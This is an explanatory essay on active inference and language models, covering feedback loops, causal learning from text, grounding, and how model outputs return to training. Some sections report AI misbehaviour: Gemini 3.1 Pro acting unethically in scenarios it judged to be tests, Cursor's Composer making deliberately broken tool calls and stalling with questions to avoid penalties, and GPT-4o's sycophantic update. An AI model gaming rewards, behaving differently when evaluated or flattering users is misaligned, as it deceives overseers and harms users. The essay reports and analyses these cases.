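3. The developer updates the model continuously, using its outputs and users' responses as the training signal.

How far each of these operates today is an empirical question. Kulveit and colleagues define a loop as tighter when the delay is shorter, when successive models share more of their weights, and when the interaction makes up a larger share of the training data. A loop can be tight on one of these measures and loose on another. The K2 Team trained its new networks from scratch, so even if its corpus had been full of the older model's writing, the two would have shared no trained weights. A chatbot fine-tuned on last month's conversations might keep almost all its weights but learn from only a few thousand exchanges. Kulveit and colleagues offer no way to weigh the measures against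 each other, so it is hard to say exactly how tight a given loop is.

They did expect companies to push all three, because customers will pay for a model that adapts quickly to new information and can work on its own.

### What a tighter loop would do

Kulveit and colleagues predict that as the feedback loop tightens, models will become more agent-like and self-aware, and will increasingly bring the world closer to what they believe.

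To explain self-awareness, Kulveit and colleagues imagine a person whose only sensory input is the feeds from dozens of security cameras. The person could build a good model of the building and still not know which of the people on the screens they are. Knowing their own hair colour would help, but waving a hand would be a very effective way to find out, because only one figure on the screens would wave. A language model in pretraining can't act and observe the result like this, and Kulveit told Filan that it doesn't need a model of itself as a cause.

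Filan replied that the person could look for the desk with all the monitors and conclude that they were sitting there. Kulveit agreed that the person could work this out without acting, but thought it would be slower and less reliable. He also mentioned the prediction that a model trained on a lot of web text about chatbots should guess that it is ChatGPT, which he said seemed to be coming true. Models from other developers often did give that name. This is decent evidence that models use descriptions to work out what they are. It doesn't show that acting helps, because the models inferred their wrong answer from descriptions, much as a person might try to identify themselves by hair colour.

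Active inference research also raises some doubt about whether observing its effects is enough for a system to recognise them as its own. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) sorts systems with Markov blankets into several kinds. In the kind it calls "strange", active states don't directly influence internal ones, so the system has to infer its own actions from what it senses. A series of language models would resemble this if one model's output affected the next model's weights only through the text that comes back. Yet according to *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, a strange system may act without being able to infer that it is the author of its actions. That inference may require beliefs about its own beliefs. If so, a model in a closed loop could get plenty of evidence about its effects without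 inferring that it caused them.

The most unusual of the three predictions is that a model's beliefs will pull the world toward them. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives an example from mathematics, in which some computation inside a GPT model produces a particularly good way to explain a formula. Many people learn the explanation from ChatGPT, and it spreads to papers and blogs. The next model is trained on those texts, and if it has or develops the same computation, training will reinforce it.

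This resembles the case of the person who expected a cup of tea. Suppose that the model gives the explanation's key phrase a probability of 0.1 wherever the formula comes up, but people have so far used the phrase only one time in a hundred. Training on the existing text would push the probability down towards 0.01. But if the explanation spreads until people use the phrase one time in ten, training would no longer lower the probability, because people's writing would have changed to match the model's original prediction.

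The post says that none of this requires GPT to want anything, have intentions or be an agent in the usual sense. A catchy tune also spreads without intending to. Kulveit prefers to think of a dynamical system in which some feedback loops pull the model closer to the world and others pull the world closer to the model. The example doesn't settle whether training would favour computations because they change the world, since it is readers who select the explanation, and they pass it on because it is good.

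Language models may also have nothing like prior preferences, so it's unclear what states of the world they would act to bring about. According to *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025), a language model's predictions come from past text and the statistics of language, whereas an organism's predictions must also fit the states in which it lives.

Tschantz suggests that a language model's learned distribution might play the same role as a body's expectation of being at 37 °C. After "The cat sat on", the model predicts "the mat" and writes it. If some outside process kept inserting unlikely words into a history of human tool use, the model would steer the text back towards likelier sequences. But he adds that if the inserted words were predictable and all related to bronze, the model would move on to describing the Bronze Age. That looks more like adapting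 its expectations than acting to fulfil them, whereas a body that gets colder still expects 37 °C.

In a conversation with Filan, Kulveit accepted that a model fresh from pretraining has no real equivalent of fixed priors, though it might nudge reality slightly towards what it had learned. He thinks post-training partly supplies them by fixing beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan pointed out that people can undo the safety training of very large models for less than a hundred dollars, which would be surprising if that training had given the models deep priors. Kulveit agreed that what post-training instils is much shallower than what humans have, because developers try to add preferences to a model of the world that is already finished.

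### Actions as beliefs that make themselves true

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a forum post from July 2026, tries to define actions and goals for a system that only predicts, without using a reward or a utility function. It defines actions as beliefs that become more likely to be true when the predictor holds them. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because, whenever the person believes it, their arm makes it true. Goals are beliefs that the predictor considers probable and that depend on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" isn't a goal because it will happen whatever the person does. "I will freeze" isn't one either because, although it depends on what the person does, they don't expect it.

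This definition of action is too broad. The belief "I will be hydrated" also tends to make itself true, but being hydrated is a result of drinking, not something a person does directly. The post's appendix narrows the definition using the idea of a Markov blanket. Influence runs from the predictor's beliefs to an actuator, such as an arm, and from there to the world. The actions are the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that screens off the rest of the predictor's beliefs from the actuator. Once the arm is set to lift the glass, the person's expectation of being hydrated has no further effect on the arm.

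For a language model, the definition separates pretraining from deployment. In pretraining, giving "tea" a probability of 0.9 has no effect on whether "tea" is the next word in the text. When the model is generating text and the program samples directly from its probabilities, the same 0.9 makes "tea" the next word nine times in ten. The same kind of prediction is therefore only a belief in pretraining but close to an action in deployment. The full definition also requires the predictor to represent its own beliefs and know that they have this effect. The post argues that post-training pushes models toward meeting this requirement, because a good assistant has to model what its users expect of it.

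The post's main evidence comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studied how Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved when it recognised that a test scenario was artificial. The model might conclude that unethical behaviour was expected and go ahead if it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation, but it avoided the bait if it took the scenario for a trap. It still behaved unethically about a quarter of the time when it believed it was being evaluated. In one case, it called the prompt a safety sandbox and noted that the AI in the story had blackmail material, which it said "perfectly fits the scenario".

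According to the post, a system with stable preferences would favour the same outcome in every setting, whereas Gemini inferred what kind of story it was in and continued it. That is plausible, and the results fit the idea of a self-predictor, but they don't rule out a more familiar explanation. A model that had learned to give graders what they want would also treat puzzles and traps differently.

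Long-term goals are harder for the theory to explain. Most Olympic medalists didn't start out believing they would win a medal, so by the post's definition winning wasn't yet a goal. The post proposes that such people have a strong bias towards the belief "I will win an Olympic medal", and that their other beliefs, such as those about diet and exercise, adjust to fit it. This bias is very close to a prior preference, so the theory seems to need what pretraining doesn't provide. The post also acknowledges that it has no complete mathematical model.

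### Is a list of probabilities a belief?

Tschantz has a more technical reservation. In most active inference models, the internal states themselves encode a probability distribution, typically over the hidden causes of what the system senses. A language model outputs probabilities, but it isn't obvious that its internal states encode beliefs in this way. An almanac might give a 30 per cent chance of rain for every day in April without representing the weather fronts that cause rain.

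The distinction matters because the divergence term in free energy concerns beliefs about hidden states. If a language model has no such beliefs, that term does not apply. The model would still reduce surprise in training, but it wouldn't be doing what the theory calls perception. Tschantz allows that some arguments might justify attributing implicit beliefs of this kind to a language model.

He has also helped develop a way of approaching the question. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, distinguish being a model from having one, and illustrate the difference with James Watt's steam engine governor. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes how the governor works. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two metal balls attached. As the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage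 closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. An observer can describe the governor as inferring the engine's speed, and in that sense it is a model of its environment, but it doesn't have a model that it uses to make inferences.

Seth and colleagues say that having a model comes in degrees, and that we are justified in saying a system has one if doing so leads to new, testable predictions. For a language model, researchers could look for internal states that track facts the text doesn't make explicit, then alter those states and see whether the output changes accordingly. Kulveit and colleagues cite research of this general kind as evidence that language models develop a model of the world. Such findings are a better answer to Tschantz's reservation than the translation between vocabularies, which would work just as well for a network that was only a very large almanac.

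### Does the description fit too much?

A theory that can describe a steam valve as making inferences may not tell us much when it describes a chatbot that way. Steven Byrnes makes this complaint about the free energy principle, the general principle behind active inference, in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*. He calls it an "unfalsifiable tautology" when it is offered as an account of the whole brain. He does not object to narrower hypotheses, such as the claim that particular brain circuits perform calculations involving free energy, because those could turn out to be false.

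Defenders of the free energy principle tend to accept that it can't be falsified and argue that this is no great fault. *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) compares it with the principle of least action in physics. With enough ingenuity, someone could fit any observed path to a rival principle of "prime action", on which every particle moves so as to make its action a prime number. Neither principle can be refuted, but least action is better because it generally yields simple and elegant descriptions. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* argues that active inference will fail as a general theory of agency, because it can't handle certain ways in which inference depends on context, but that it can still be useful, as Newtonian mechanics is.

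By that standard, active inference is useful here only if we can use it to learn something about language models that we wouldn't otherwise have known. The record so far is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues list the prediction that merely minimising prediction error is enough to learn complex representations of the world, but they call it "obvious in hindsight", and by 2023 they could already cite evidence for it. Kulveit told Filan that the theory is unfinished, like quantum mechanics in the 1920s, and that its most ambitious versions may go too far.

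The predictions about closing the loop are easier to falsify. They also don't depend on the terminology of active inference, since *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* says readers who dislike it can think of a control loop between a model and the world. A developer could train two otherwise similar models, one on text that includes the results of its predecessor's conversations and one on the same amount of text from elsewhere, then test how well each recognises its own effects. If the model with the tighter loop did no better, that would count against the prediction about self-awareness, even if language models could still be described in terms of active inference.

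## Whether meaning and causal knowledge can be learned from text alone

Pezzulo and colleagues claim that a learner has to act to understand, while Kulveit and colleagues think acting makes only a difference of degree. Part of the disagreement is about causal knowledge, or knowing what would happen if someone changed something, which researchers can test for. The rest is about meaning, where the answer depends partly on how one defines "meaning".

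### What observation leaves undecided

Suppose a diary records, for each of 100 days, whether its owner exercised and whether they were in a good mood. On 40 days they did both, and on 40 days neither. On 10 days they exercised in a bad mood, and on the last 10 they were in a good mood without exercising. Perhaps exercise lifts this person's mood, or perhaps a good mood gets them out of the house. Both explanations fit the diary perfectly, because a joint probability can be split in either direction:

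p(exercise, mood) = p(exercise) × p(mood | exercise) = p(mood) × p(exercise | mood)

For a day with exercise and a good mood, both explanations give a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Their predictions differ only when someone intervenes. If a doctor makes the person exercise every day, the first explanation predicts a good mood on 80 per cent of days, while the second predicts 50 per cent, the same as before. A model trained to predict the diary would have the same average surprise, about 1.72 bits per day, whichever explanation it used. The training loss therefore can't distinguish the true explanation from the false one, even with a longer diary. Observation alone usually doesn't reveal the direction of cause, though it does in special cases.

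Like the library of past experiments in Clark's comparison, a diary written in sentences can also report interventions. The owner might write that they didn't feel like running, went because their doctor insisted, and felt much better afterwards. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about training corpora, which contain many scientific articles and accounts of how people tracked down a software bug.

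They were replying to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had argued that a system fitted to observed data can learn only associations, however good the fit. Pearl's argument applies to the table but not fully, if at all, to the written diary. But a reader of the diary still has to work out which events someone caused on purpose, and people write down many wrong causal explanations.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

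A model can learn a single causal fact by reading it, such as that treading on a cat's tail leads to scratches. Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a passive learner could also learn a method for discovering causes that nobody had recorded.

One experiment used a small artificial world with five variables, A to E, whose causal links were redrawn at random in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn, recorded how the others changed, and then chose the action that would most increase a target variable. A neural network learned only to predict the expert's actions, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and the network chose its own actions.

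The network set the variables one by one, as the expert had, and then used the new link to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best ones than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value of the target, or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, five of which were marked as relevant by a cue, it also experimented correctly on sets of variables it had never seen the expert test.

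Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that had only been pretrained. They described a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features determines which object earns a reward. The player isn't told which feature it is, but can make an object unique in one feature, pick it up and see whether the reward comes. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever determined the reward. Chinchilla could then solve a game in which the third did, but only when the examples included explanations and reasoning.

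These are modest tests. The causal networks were small and had no cycles, the expert's demonstrations were near-perfect, and Chinchilla chose from a list of options after the researchers had selected prompts that worked well. Lampinen and colleagues also stress that active learning is often more effective than passive learning. But the results count against the claim that a learner must act during training to acquire a strategy for finding causes. Follow-up experiments showed that the network did have to act at test time, since observing a new system was not enough. A model's passive training may therefore matter less than whether it can run experiments after deployment.

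### Choosing what to test

Later studies gave models that opportunity. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put language models in a simulated laboratory, where a hidden set of equations linked the properties of some crystals to the frequency at which they resonate. A model could read earlier measurements and change some properties of one crystal. It then had to predict the frequency of another crystal and state which properties affected which. Yang and colleagues scored the model's account of these causal links from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it named every link and invented none.

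A learner can predict well from observation while having the wrong account of what causes what. On systems with six variables, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predicted correctly 92 per cent of the time from measurements alone, but scored 0.47 on identifying the causal links. When it also made its own interventions, its accuracy fell to 80 per cent and its score on the links rose to 0.80.

Yang and colleagues also gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, a ready-made series of well-chosen interventions. On four-variable systems its predictions improved from 48 to 90 per cent correct, but it identified the links less well than when it chose its own interventions. This fits the view of Pezzulo and colleagues that gathering one's own evidence matters. However, the researchers tested only one small model this way, and many failures had simpler causes. Models tended to stop with about half their interventions unused,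 and the hypotheses in failed runs often contradicted data the model had already collected. When GPT-5-mini was given one extra step to check its hypothesis against the data, its accuracy rose from 48 to 60 per cent.

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a harder problem. The output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments and about 25 controls with which to find the cause and recommend a repair. The descriptions sound realistic, but the researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so a model could not rely on what it had read about greenhouses.

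On a separate set of questions that specified which comparison to make, nine of 17 models scored at least 96 per cent with at least one version of the test software. On the repair task, GPT-6 Astra found a working repair and explained it correctly in 43 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in fewer than 4 per cent, although Gemini had been among the best at answering causal questions. When two independent causes had to be fixed, no model succeeded more than 6 per cent of the time.

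When scored only on whether the repair worked, Astra, the best model, succeeded in 53 per cent of cases. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them succeeded in 51 per cent. Astra therefore experimented about as well as the program, at least where its training text couldn't help.

The models failed at different points. Most of the open-weight models individually tested a control that acted on the cause in fewer than half of the cases. The two GPT-6 models did so in more than 90 per cent, but only about half of their investigations reached a working repair. Their failed answers most often lacked the right dose or a second control. Pretraining never requires a model to choose a test, which may explain some of these failures, but part of the difficulty was memory. The standard test showed a model only its latest result and its own notes, and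 when Chen and colleagues supplied the whole history, Astra's score rose from 41 to 56 per cent. These models have also been through post-training, so neither their successes nor their failures show what can be learned from text alone. Chinchilla is a better test of that, but Lampinen and colleagues gave it a much easier task.

### Moving and watching

The classic evidence that action matters for learning comes from an experiment Richard Held and Alan Hein reported in 1963 on ten pairs of kittens raised in the dark. They placed each pair in a lit carousel, where one kitten walked and pulled the other around through a mechanical linkage, so that both received equivalent visual stimulation. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked put out a paw correctly when approaching a surface, avoided the deep side of a visual cliff (an apparent drop), and blinked at an approaching object. The kittens that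 had been carried failed all three tests.

This is strong evidence that seeing alone isn't enough to learn to guide the body by sight. But all three tests depend on connecting vision with movement, which the carried kittens had little chance to learn. The experiment is much weaker evidence about knowledge that doesn't guide a body, such as which of two drugs cures an infection. It would therefore be more relevant to a robot trained only on video than to a model that answers questions in text.

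*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable experiment on causal reasoning in 306 adults. Participants had four objects and a machine that switched on when the right ones were placed on it. Either any one of the causal objects was enough, or all of them had to be on it at once, a rule people find harder to work out. The two possible rules and 16 possible sets of causal objects gave 32 hypotheses at the start.

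People in one group chose their own tests. Each person in a second group watched the tests and results of someone from the first, so they had the same evidence. People in a third group proposed tests but received the results of another person's tests. Under the harder rule, 69 per cent of the people who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched and 12 per cent of those who proposed tests but received someone else's results.

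The second group shows that acting helps people even when it adds no evidence, probably because they can choose tests that settle whatever they are unsure about at the time. Only the third group resembles the carried kittens, whose view changed regardless of what they did. A model in pretraining is more like someone in the second group, since it can read about a test together with its result. By this comparison, learning passively is harder than learning by acting, but far from impossible.

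Samiei and colleagues gave six language models the same task and let them choose their own tests. Under the harder rule, GPT-5 found both the rule and the objects in 22 of 24 trials, while people who chose their own tests succeeded 34 times out of 51. The weakest model, DeepSeek's chat model, succeeded in one of 24 trials. Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally fall short of the best human explorers under this rule, but they selected those people for their perfect scores. The differences between the models are more informative. All six learned mainly from text, so learning from text can't by itself explain why some experiment so much better than others.

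### Following instructions in an invented language

On some views, a system could make good causal predictions without knowing what any of its words mean. A blunt version of this doubt is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only reproduce patterns in which words tend to occur together. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested a strong form of this claim. They described fictional languages to several models in ordinary English, without giving examples, and designed the languages so that a correct answer would look very unlike normal text. A model that relied only on familiar word patterns should therefore have tended to answer wrongly.

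The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen, running Qwen both with and without its step-by-step "thinking", and collected 50 outputs from each for every rule. One group of prompts concerned letter pairs that are rare in English. Some of these prompts asked for an ordinary story, some listed the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary story, and some presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. Listing the pairs had little effect on GPT-4o's typical output, raising their share of the text from zero to about 0.2 per cent, but asking for a story in the new language raised it to 57 per cent.

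Another rule required a second, irrelevant verb beside every main verb. When the instructions stressed that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every model used less closely related pairs, even though neighbouring verbs in English are usually related.

The hardest prompts required translation between two invented languages. In one task, the suffix "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so a model that copied it would change the meaning. The other task replaced letters with digits and punctuation marks. Qwen with thinking sometimes matched the answer key exactly. On the task with digits, its typical answer had a similarity of 0.65 to the correct one, on a scale where 1 is a match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero.

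To check whether the models could have seen the answers before, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight training corpora for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts, which makes it hard to explain the results by word patterns alone. At least some models must represent what an instruction requires and use this to override what usually comes next. Zimmerman and colleagues call this an existence proof that models can form such abstractions, but say it is not evidence of reasoning, or of understanding equivalent to a person's.

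Llama is the most relevant model to the question of what text alone can teach, and the researchers included it because it had been pretrained but not post-trained. It gave the weakest evidence. It moved in the right direction on the verbs and the easier translation, but its use of the rare letter pairs barely depended on whether the prompt asked for them. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that pretraining may produce the necessary abstractions and post-training may make a model use them. But the models also differ in size and design, so this study can't show which of these differences explains Llama's weaker results.

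### Borrowed grounding

Following a rule about "-qw" shows that a model handles relations between symbols, but not that it connects the word "cat" to cats. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that no such connection exists inside the model. In their view, language models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it, because they work with text that people have already grounded.

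They compare how a person and a model get from a question to a claim about the world. A person can interpret written sources and also has direct experience of the world. A model processes a prompt using patterns from its training text and produces a string of tokens, which a person then interprets. No part of the model's process involves experience. On their account, a person can learn that Paris is the capital of France, whereas a model learns only that people say so in certain contexts.

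Most people who know this fact about Paris also learned it from what others said or wrote. Floridi and colleagues accept that testimony is one way people acquire grounded knowledge. The difference between people and language models must therefore lie in people's experience of cities and governments, and in their ability to give reasons for a claim and take responsibility for it.

One reply is that a word gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, and a model could learn that role from text. For example, "hot" is the opposite of "cold" and is related to fire. Floridi and colleagues answer that in people these roles depend on sensory experience and social life, so a model that copies the roles has only a faint version of the meaning. Anyone who thinks the roles are enough for meaning will think this answer assumes its conclusion.

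Floridi and colleagues also discuss experimental evidence that models connect words with surroundings. In work by Wu and colleagues, a matching scene or caption led a model to give a word a higher probability than word co-occurrence would predict. The researchers traced the effect to particular components of the network, and disabling some of them lowered the probability again. Floridi and colleagues reply that an image is just another representation, made by people with cameras, so the model has linked two kinds of human content. They argue similarly that robots process sensor data instead of experiencing the world as people do.

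This reply may also rule out grounding in brains. According to active inference, a brain has no direct access to the world and has to infer what caused the signals that cross its Markov blanket. If processing signals from a sensor rules out grounding, it isn't obvious why processing signals from a retina doesn't. Floridi and colleagues could answer that only people have conscious experience and take part in social practices of giving reasons, but their argument would then depend on consciousness and responsibility rather than on where the data came from. They acknowledge that it remains contentious whether sufficiently sophisticated contact with the world could ground a system's symbols.

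Floridi and colleagues also expect less than Clark does from closing the loop between action and perception. Clark thinks a system that acts and registers the effects would begin to have its own grasp of the world. Floridi and colleagues treat the results of web searches and code as more content for the model to process, and they argue that a model doesn't acquire grounding no matter how often it repeats such steps.

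In *Grounded world models*, Pezzulo and colleagues define knowledge as grounded when it comes from open-ended, lived experience of interacting with an environment, rather than from distilling passively received sensory input or text. By that definition, a model trained only on text has no grounded knowledge, and testing its answers could not show otherwise.

Their own example of the roundworm *C. elegans* complicates this. Researchers held a worm still and recorded 109 of its neurons. The activity passed through patterns corresponding to crawling forwards, reversing and turning, although the worm received no feedback from movement. Pezzulo and colleagues describe this largely preset system as a minimal grounded model. Much of the worm's model must therefore come from evolution rather than its own experience. If a worm can inherit grounding from its ancestors' interactions with the world,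 it's less clear why a language model couldn't inherit some from the people who wrote its training text. One difference is that the worm inherits a model of its own body, which it uses to move, whereas a language model inherits descriptions of people's lives.

### A ceiling on human data

In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that interaction would remove the limit that human data may impose on a learner, because a system that acts can generate new data indefinitely and may find solutions no person has thought of.

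The network in the five-variable experiment found causal links that were missing from its training data, but it found them by experimenting, using the expert's method. The expert already acted optimally, so the experiment couldn't have shown the network outperforming it.

Mathematics provides a harder test. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, discusses OpenAI's result, which came with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic reported that its model had found the core algorithm without human input. Researchers had relied on the hypothesis in many other results, so these systems can't have copied the answer from human text. Training on human data evidently doesn't limit a model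 to what people have already worked out.

But these systems didn't learn only from human data. Developers also train such models on their own attempts at problems, which in mathematics a program can check without human judgement. That is much closer to the interactive learning that Pezzulo and colleagues recommend than to learning from text alone. The refutation is evidence against a ceiling on systems that begin with human text, but it may also support the claim that they need feedback on their own attempts to get past what people know. A fairer test would start with two copies of a pretrained network, train one further on its own attempts, and give both the same computing time on open problems. If the copy trained only on human text also proved new theorems, that would count strongly against the ceiling claim, at least for mathematics.

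Success in mathematics might not carry over to other fields. A proof follows from its axioms, so a system can in principle reach it by thinking about what it has read. Existing text doesn't imply whether an untested drug works, so even a model that had read every medical paper would need someone to give the drug to patients. The model doesn't have to run the trial itself, though. If it proposes a trial and doctors run it and publish the outcome, a later model can learn the answer by reading.

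## How a model's outputs return to it, and how fast

Some effects of a model's outputs return to it within seconds, while others, such as the result of a drug trial, might take years. The return paths also differ in whether they change the model's weights and, if so, in what the training is designed to improve. Much of this has changed since Kulveit and colleagues described the feedback loop in 2023.

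### Within a conversation

The quickest path runs through the model's context. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the research team at the code-editor company Cursor, sets out how a coding agent works. The agent receives a task x and takes an action a₁, such as running a test. The computer returns a response y₁, perhaps an error message. The model then draws each new action from a probability distribution that depends on everything so far:

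p(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

If y₁ shows that a file is missing, the model is likely to create that file next. The response usually arrives within seconds or minutes, and the model's weights stay the same throughout.

Filan was right that the loop is already closed, if closing it only requires that a model's outputs change something and that the change comes back as input. This is more obvious for an agent using a computer than for a chatbot. Kulveit stressed that the model keeps nothing after a conversation, but he still expected some effect within a long one. He thought the model would probably get better at acting as an agent, and he wouldn't have been surprised if it also came to understand better what it was.

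Developers have since found ways to extend such episodes. Cursor's team trained Composer 2 on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. On long tasks, the model also writes summaries of its progress and continues from them. During training, the reward for the final result also applies to the summaries, so the model learns which details are worth writing down. The summaries act as a kind of memory, but they don't change the model's weights once it is in use.

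### Training on the results of tasks

During training, the same kind of episode does change the weights. Cursor's team started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it further to predict the next token, mostly in code. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each coding problem several times in a simulated copy of the editor. An attempt's score depended on whether the code was correct and concise and followed good engineering practice.

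Attempts can take a long time, so one set of machines runs them while another updates the weights. The machines running an attempt can load new weights partway through, so the end of the attempt may come from a slightly different network than the beginning. In this respect the model is much like a person, whose brain changes only slightly between moving a hand and seeing the result.

However, the updates don't train the model to predict the computer's responses, which only serve as context for the next action. Predicting the exact wording of an error message would help in training only if it led the model to write better code.

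Prediction still helps indirectly. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes an experiment in which Cursor's team gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of extra next-token training, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. Copies with lower prediction loss earned higher rewards after the same number of steps. Active inference uses one principle to explain both learning and acting, whereas Cursor's team used prediction to build up the model's knowledge and a separate reward to shape how the model used it.

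### Learning from users within hours

A simulated code editor leaves out the user, who is much harder to simulate than a computer. According to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), developers still usually train models before deployment, on prepared data and in simulated environments. Cursor is an exception.

Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In 2025 the model handled over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. They turned users' responses into rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

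0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15. At 10 per cent, the expected reward is −0.15, so the model does better to show nothing.

This method needs feedback on the current version of the model, so Cursor released new versions throughout the day. It took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Among other things, it learned to make no suggestion when it couldn't predict what the user would do next.

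By 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, its agent for editing files and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours, which Cursor can repeat several times a day. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it. Users typically react within an hour of an edit. In a controlled comparison, the gains were small. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

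Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor calculated its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so Composer began to make broken tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Both habits could arise without the model knowing anything about its training, since updates favour whatever avoids a penalty. But a model that only read existing text would not have received the feedback that produced them.

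RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* explains how other developers can build a similar loop with open-source software. It counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds.

A system at Tencent comes closer to what Kulveit and colleagues had in mind, because it trains a model to produce an outcome rather than to earn a reward. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers ended up with after seeing its suggestions. The system records the code on either side of the cursor and tracks the gap between them as the programmer accepts, changes or overwrites a suggestion. When the programmer moves on, the system treats the code in the gap as the right answer. A second model trims that code to the length of a useful suggestion, and the first model learns to produce the trimmed version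 from the original context. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent.

Suppose a programmer would have called a variable "total" but accepts a model's suggestion to call it "sum". The finished code contains "sum" because the model predicted it, and if this example passes the system's checks, training makes "sum" more probable next time. This is a small example of the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues described, with the same model learning from the result. The effect is probably modest here, because programmers need working code and will overwrite wrong suggestions.

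### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

Chatbot developers' policies on collecting users' conversations don't show how much those conversations affect training. After an update to ChatGPT went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI explained in more detail how it uses feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each involving new post-training. In reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's responses, for instance on whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Using such ratings was not new, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes them as part of how the company teaches its models.

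The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding this behaviour back. User ratings probably made the behaviour worse, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed.

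Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. That trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was unlikely to expose a problem that the ratings had helped cause.

The release began on 24 April. By 27 April OpenAI had recognized the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. Feedback on the new model therefore reached OpenAI's staff within days, whereas updates to the weights came every few months. Because the staff restored the old weights, the model itself did not learn from the episode.

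### Text that developers make for the next model

Developers often put model-written text into the next model's training corpus deliberately, as the K2 Team did. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) examines one method, in which a model rewrites web pages in a more structured form, such as a tutorial. One combination of prompt and model produced more than 10 million documents.

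Synthetic data may well be the largest route by which one model's outputs reach the next, but much of it, such as pages rewritten by a model, enters the training corpus before any reader has responded to it. The next model can learn how the earlier model phrases things, but not what effect the text had. This is more like rereading one's own notes than like acting and observing the effects, as an active inference agent does.

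### How much of the web is machine-written

Model output that people publish returns by a longer route, through the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough estimate of how common it is there, based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers widely use for training data. In the August 2026 snapshot, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. Among English-only pages, the share was 32.8 per cent. The overall share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

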